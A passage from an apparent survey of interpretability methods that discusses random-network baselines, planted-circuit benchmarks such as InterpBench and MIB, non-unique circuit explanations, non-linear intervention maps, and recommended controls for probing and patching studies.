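| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

Replacing the activations with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects. The state at the second "John" therefore hurt the model's performance early in training and helped it later. Heads that copy the repeated name had developed before a head that suppresses it. If the effect changes smoothly between these checkpoints, it must pass through zero where the two influences cancel out. A researcher who tested the model at that checkpoint could conclude that it wasn't using the information.

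An early encoding that really has no effect may never gain one. For example, removing the depth directions barely affected accuracy in the fully trained bracket models of Sharma and colleagues.

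## Tests on random models and on models whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows for certain how an ordinary trained model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. If a probe and a patching experiment give conflicting results on Gemma or Pythia, researchers have no known mechanism to check them against, and even a detailed, plausible explanation can be wrong. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks they know more about. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a method that reports a learned mechanism there has failed. When a network has been trained to follow a chosen algorithm, researchers can check a method's results against that algorithm.

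### Findings in random networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research produces similar artefacts. They cite heat maps that still seemed to highlight the important parts of an image after researchers randomised the model's weights, and a study that found interpretable sparse autoencoder features in untrained transformers. Causal methods have the same problem. In CausalGym, for example, DAS found an effect in Pythia-1B before any training.

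Méloux and colleagues also ran three probing experiments. In the first, they trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using each layer of BERT and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer. The gap between them and the probes on the random copies widened in later layers but was not significant at any layer. In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the probes on the real model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

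In the third experiment, the researchers used a decoder model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For the random model, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was highly significant. The trained model seems to build up geographical structure, but much of what a probe recovers was already in the embeddings.

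A probe that succeeds on a random network isn't misreading the activations. Words like "terrible" leave distinctive traces even after random layers have scrambled them, so the information really is there. The mistake is to credit it to something the model learned to compute. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a method's score with its scores on B random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

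With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A probe's accuracy on a randomised model depends on which weights are random. For example, a probe might be trained to predict the subject's number from the vector at "senators", then tested on new nouns. If all the weights are random, including the embeddings, singular nouns such as "author" and "chef" share no feature that distinguishes them from plurals, so the probe should do no better than chance. If the embeddings are kept from the trained model, they already encode number, and even random attention heads will mix some of the subject's embedding into the vector at "senators". The probe might then succeed even though the model has not learned to move that information. Beating this second baseline is therefore better evidence than beating the first that the trained layers do something specific.

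### Planting a circuit

Random networks can expose false findings, but they can't show whether a method finds a mechanism that exists. Researchers can test that with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. But most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and none of its features share neurons, so a method that works on it may fail on a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses the compiled models as templates and trains more realistic transformers to follow them.

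For agreement, the template could be a program that stores the subject's number in a variable N and then chooses the verb. The researcher assigns N to one attention head and trains the transformer on three losses at once:

total loss = behaviour loss + swap loss + w · strictness loss

- The behaviour loss penalises wrong verbs on ordinary sentences.
- For the swap loss, the researcher copies N from one sentence into another in the program, and copies the head's output between the same sentences in the transformer. The loss penalises any difference between the two results.
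- For the strictness loss, the researcher swaps the output of a head that has no role in the program, and penalises any change in the transformer's answer.

Earlier work had used only the first two losses. With those alone, the assigned head could pass every swap test while other heads also influenced the answer, so the planted circuit would not fully describe the model. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until all swaps on held-out data gave the right result. The collection has 86 models, of which 85 are based on compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for two-name sentences.

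They used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole nodes, a comparison that had been inconclusive on ordinary models. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly. Syed and colleagues had found that EAP beat ACDC when tested against hand-traced circuits. Either those hand-traced circuits are an unreliable standard, or the planted circuits differ from natural ones in a way that affects the ranking.

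The second possibility is a concern because each InterpBench model performs a single task, and the one for two-name sentences has only 24 attention heads. The training also requires that swapping activations outside the circuit not change the answer, which removes the backup heads that complicate work on GPT-2. Because the training relies on these swaps, it may also favour discovery methods that use them.

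### A shared benchmark for circuits and variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets common tests for methods that researchers had previously evaluated with different tasks and metrics. It includes Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small and an InterpBench-style model with a planted circuit. The tasks include two-name sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

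The first track, circuit localisation, scores a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Suppose f is 1.5 for circuits with less than half of the edges and 1 for larger ones. CPR is 1.25, which looks excellent because it rewards any component that helps the right answer. CMD is 0.25, where 0 is ideal, because the smaller circuits exaggerate the model's preference. A researcher who wants to explain the whole mechanism, including the parts that work against the right answer, should use CMD.

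For the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, names, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, names, Qwen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
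| EAP, activations from paired prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall, but it scored below plain EAP on the planted circuit. EAP with average activations did well on the planted circuit and badly on CMD, perhaps because the CMD test replaces activations with those from paired prompts. These differences come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about the ranking. Real patching was worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can't predict the effect of removing many together.

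The second track, causal variable localisation, starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. To add 17 and 25, a model might store a carried one. If researchers replace that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method has to find the part of an activation whose replacement has this effect, and its score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer. These are the averages over layers for Llama 3.1 8B:

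| Method | Position of the right choice | Country of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |

DAS generally did best, as it did in CausalGym when methods were ranked by effect size. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. No method worked well for the variable that represents the carried 1 in arithmetic, and in Gemma the results were at chance. The models may not use that variable, so even in this benchmark a low score can come from either a poor method or a wrong hypothesis.

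In a shared task later that year, other teams tried to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two strategies worked well for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from several methods. Another recomputed the scores on repeated resamples of the data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. The best method depended on the metric.

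Work from 2026 raises doubts about faithfulness itself. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method, and tests whether the more faithful one is also closer to the reference circuit. With hand-traced references, the more faithful circuit was further from the reference in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. A flawed reference could explain some of these reversals, but they also occurred with InterpBench's planted circuits, in 2.5 to 16 percent of pairs. For EAP-IG and hand-traced references, the rate rose from 24 to 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from chance, when the ablation used average activations instead of activations from other prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lets users vary the ablation because changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

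MIB also tests only whether a method finds the right parts of a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for explaining what the components do and how they work together. It builds on InterpBench, so explanations can be checked against the program planted in each model.

### Several explanations for one network

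Testing a method against a known mechanism assumes that there is only one correct explanation of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this function in several ways, such as by checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

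When the researchers started from the network, they found many circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. They also found several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit computed. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, each algorithm passed every interchange intervention at more than one place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network represents each variable.

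Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to tell two explanations apart. Language tasks have many more inputs, but language models also contain vastly more candidate circuits, too many to enumerate.

Richer interventions are one way to distinguish between equally faithful circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which nodes A and B both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". Either node alone makes a perfectly faithful circuit, so choosing the smallest faithful circuit would rule out the complete one. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Interventions of this kind rule out both single-node circuits, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In a language model, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the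 candidates.

Another reply, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues consider legitimate, is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they help people predict or control the model. Varied tests are still necessary, because somebody who had found only B would wrongly expect that setting A has no effect. A researcher who believes the network implements one particular algorithm also needs evidence that excludes the others.

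### When the map does the work

DAS looks for a variable along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues examined what happens without that restriction. They transformed the activation with an invertible map φ, swapped some of the new coordinates, and transformed the result back:

h* = φ⁻¹(φ(base activation), with some coordinates taken from φ(source activation))

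They proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output is reachable from some activation at each layer.

The proof is technical, but a lookup table illustrates the idea. If each sentence has its own activation, a flexible map can identify the sentence from its activation and label it "singular" or "plural". After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network output the desired verb, so the intervention works every time even though the map has done the computation.

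Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this are learnable in practice. They used two-name sentences and the hypothesis that a model tracks the order in which the names repeat. Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a non-linear map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on held-out examples at every checkpoint they tested, including the untrained one. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, so restricting the maps to linear ones helped to separate a learned mechanism from a random network.

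The obvious reply is to keep the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks which maps should count as evidence, and notes that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Othello-GPT, a smaller model, had seemed to represent its board non-linearly until Nanda and colleagues found labels for which the representation was linear. But the lack of known examples is only limited evidence that there are none, because most researchers search with linear tools.

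Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations, like those in DAS, were too weak for some tasks, but adding a general linear step made false pathways more likely. The debate over which maps to allow closely resembles the older one about how complex a probe should be, and neither has an agreed solution.

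The problem also affects benchmark scores. In the shared task, one team added non-linear layers to DAS during training and raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the method found variables the model uses. The concern may be smaller here than with the maps Sutter and colleagues used, because the extra layers operate only during training, but the higher score alone doesn't show that the method found such variables.

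### A counting model in which patching and probing disagree

Even simple linear probes and ordinary patching can lead to different conclusions about the same activations. The clearest example is *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, October 2025), which studies a vision transformer rather than a language model. The model divides an image into patches, processes each patch at its own position, and reads its answer from an extra position called CLS. Huang and Chang trained it to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did with 100 percent accuracy.

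In one experiment, they took an image with two shapes and removed one of them. They then copied the activation of the remaining shape from the first image into the second. The shape was the same in both, yet in the middle layers the patch changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes and patches gave these results:

| Position | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
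| A shape | middle | poorly | yes |
| A shape | final | yes, over 90% | no |
| CLS | middle | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS | final | yes | yes |

The contrast in the first row may be smaller than it looks, because the two methods had different tasks. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A vague signal for "more shapes than this" could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. This would also explain why, when the full image had four shapes and the altered one had one, patching raised the answer to 2 or 3 but never to 4. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 coordinates, which makes overfitting likely, although the same amount of data was enough for CLS. A probe trained only to tell one shape from two would be a fairer comparison.

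Some of this also applies to decoder models. The last position in a sentence has a role similar to CLS, because the prediction depends on it and attention keeps adding information to it. Liang and Pan found a similar mismatch in a decoder model in their study of latent thoughts.

The exact pattern across positions doesn't carry over to decoder models. In the vision transformer, every patch can receive information from the whole image, so each shape's position can eventually encode the total. In a decoder, the vector at "author" never receives information from later words. Its final-layer activation still determines the model's prediction for the word after "author", but it can't affect a verb that the model predicts at "senators".

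### Controls to report

Each of these problems has a control, and most of the controls take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can randomise one block of a network, randomly rotate its activations or shuffle the labels without retraining the model.

| Control | In a probing study | In an intervention study |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Train the same probe on at least 20 random copies, and state which weights are random | Repeat the whole search on random copies, including any learned direction or map |
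| Arbitrary targets | Give the probe a control task | Check whether the method can also force arbitrary answers |
| Simple baseline | Probe the embeddings alone | Patch random directions or components of the same size, and the whole activation |
| New material | Test on new words and sentence templates | Do the same, and test circuits with a second metric and type of ablation |
| Flexibility | Report results for simpler and more complex probes | Report results for simpler and more complex maps |
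| Competing explanations | Test properties that correlate with the label | Rerun the search with other seeds and data, and report every circuit or location that fits equally well |

A study that uses both patching and probing should also apply them to the same question. If the patch changes "is" to "are", the probe should distinguish singular from plural on the same sentences, at the same layer and position. The researchers should report the results for every location they tested, including those where the two methods give conflicting results.
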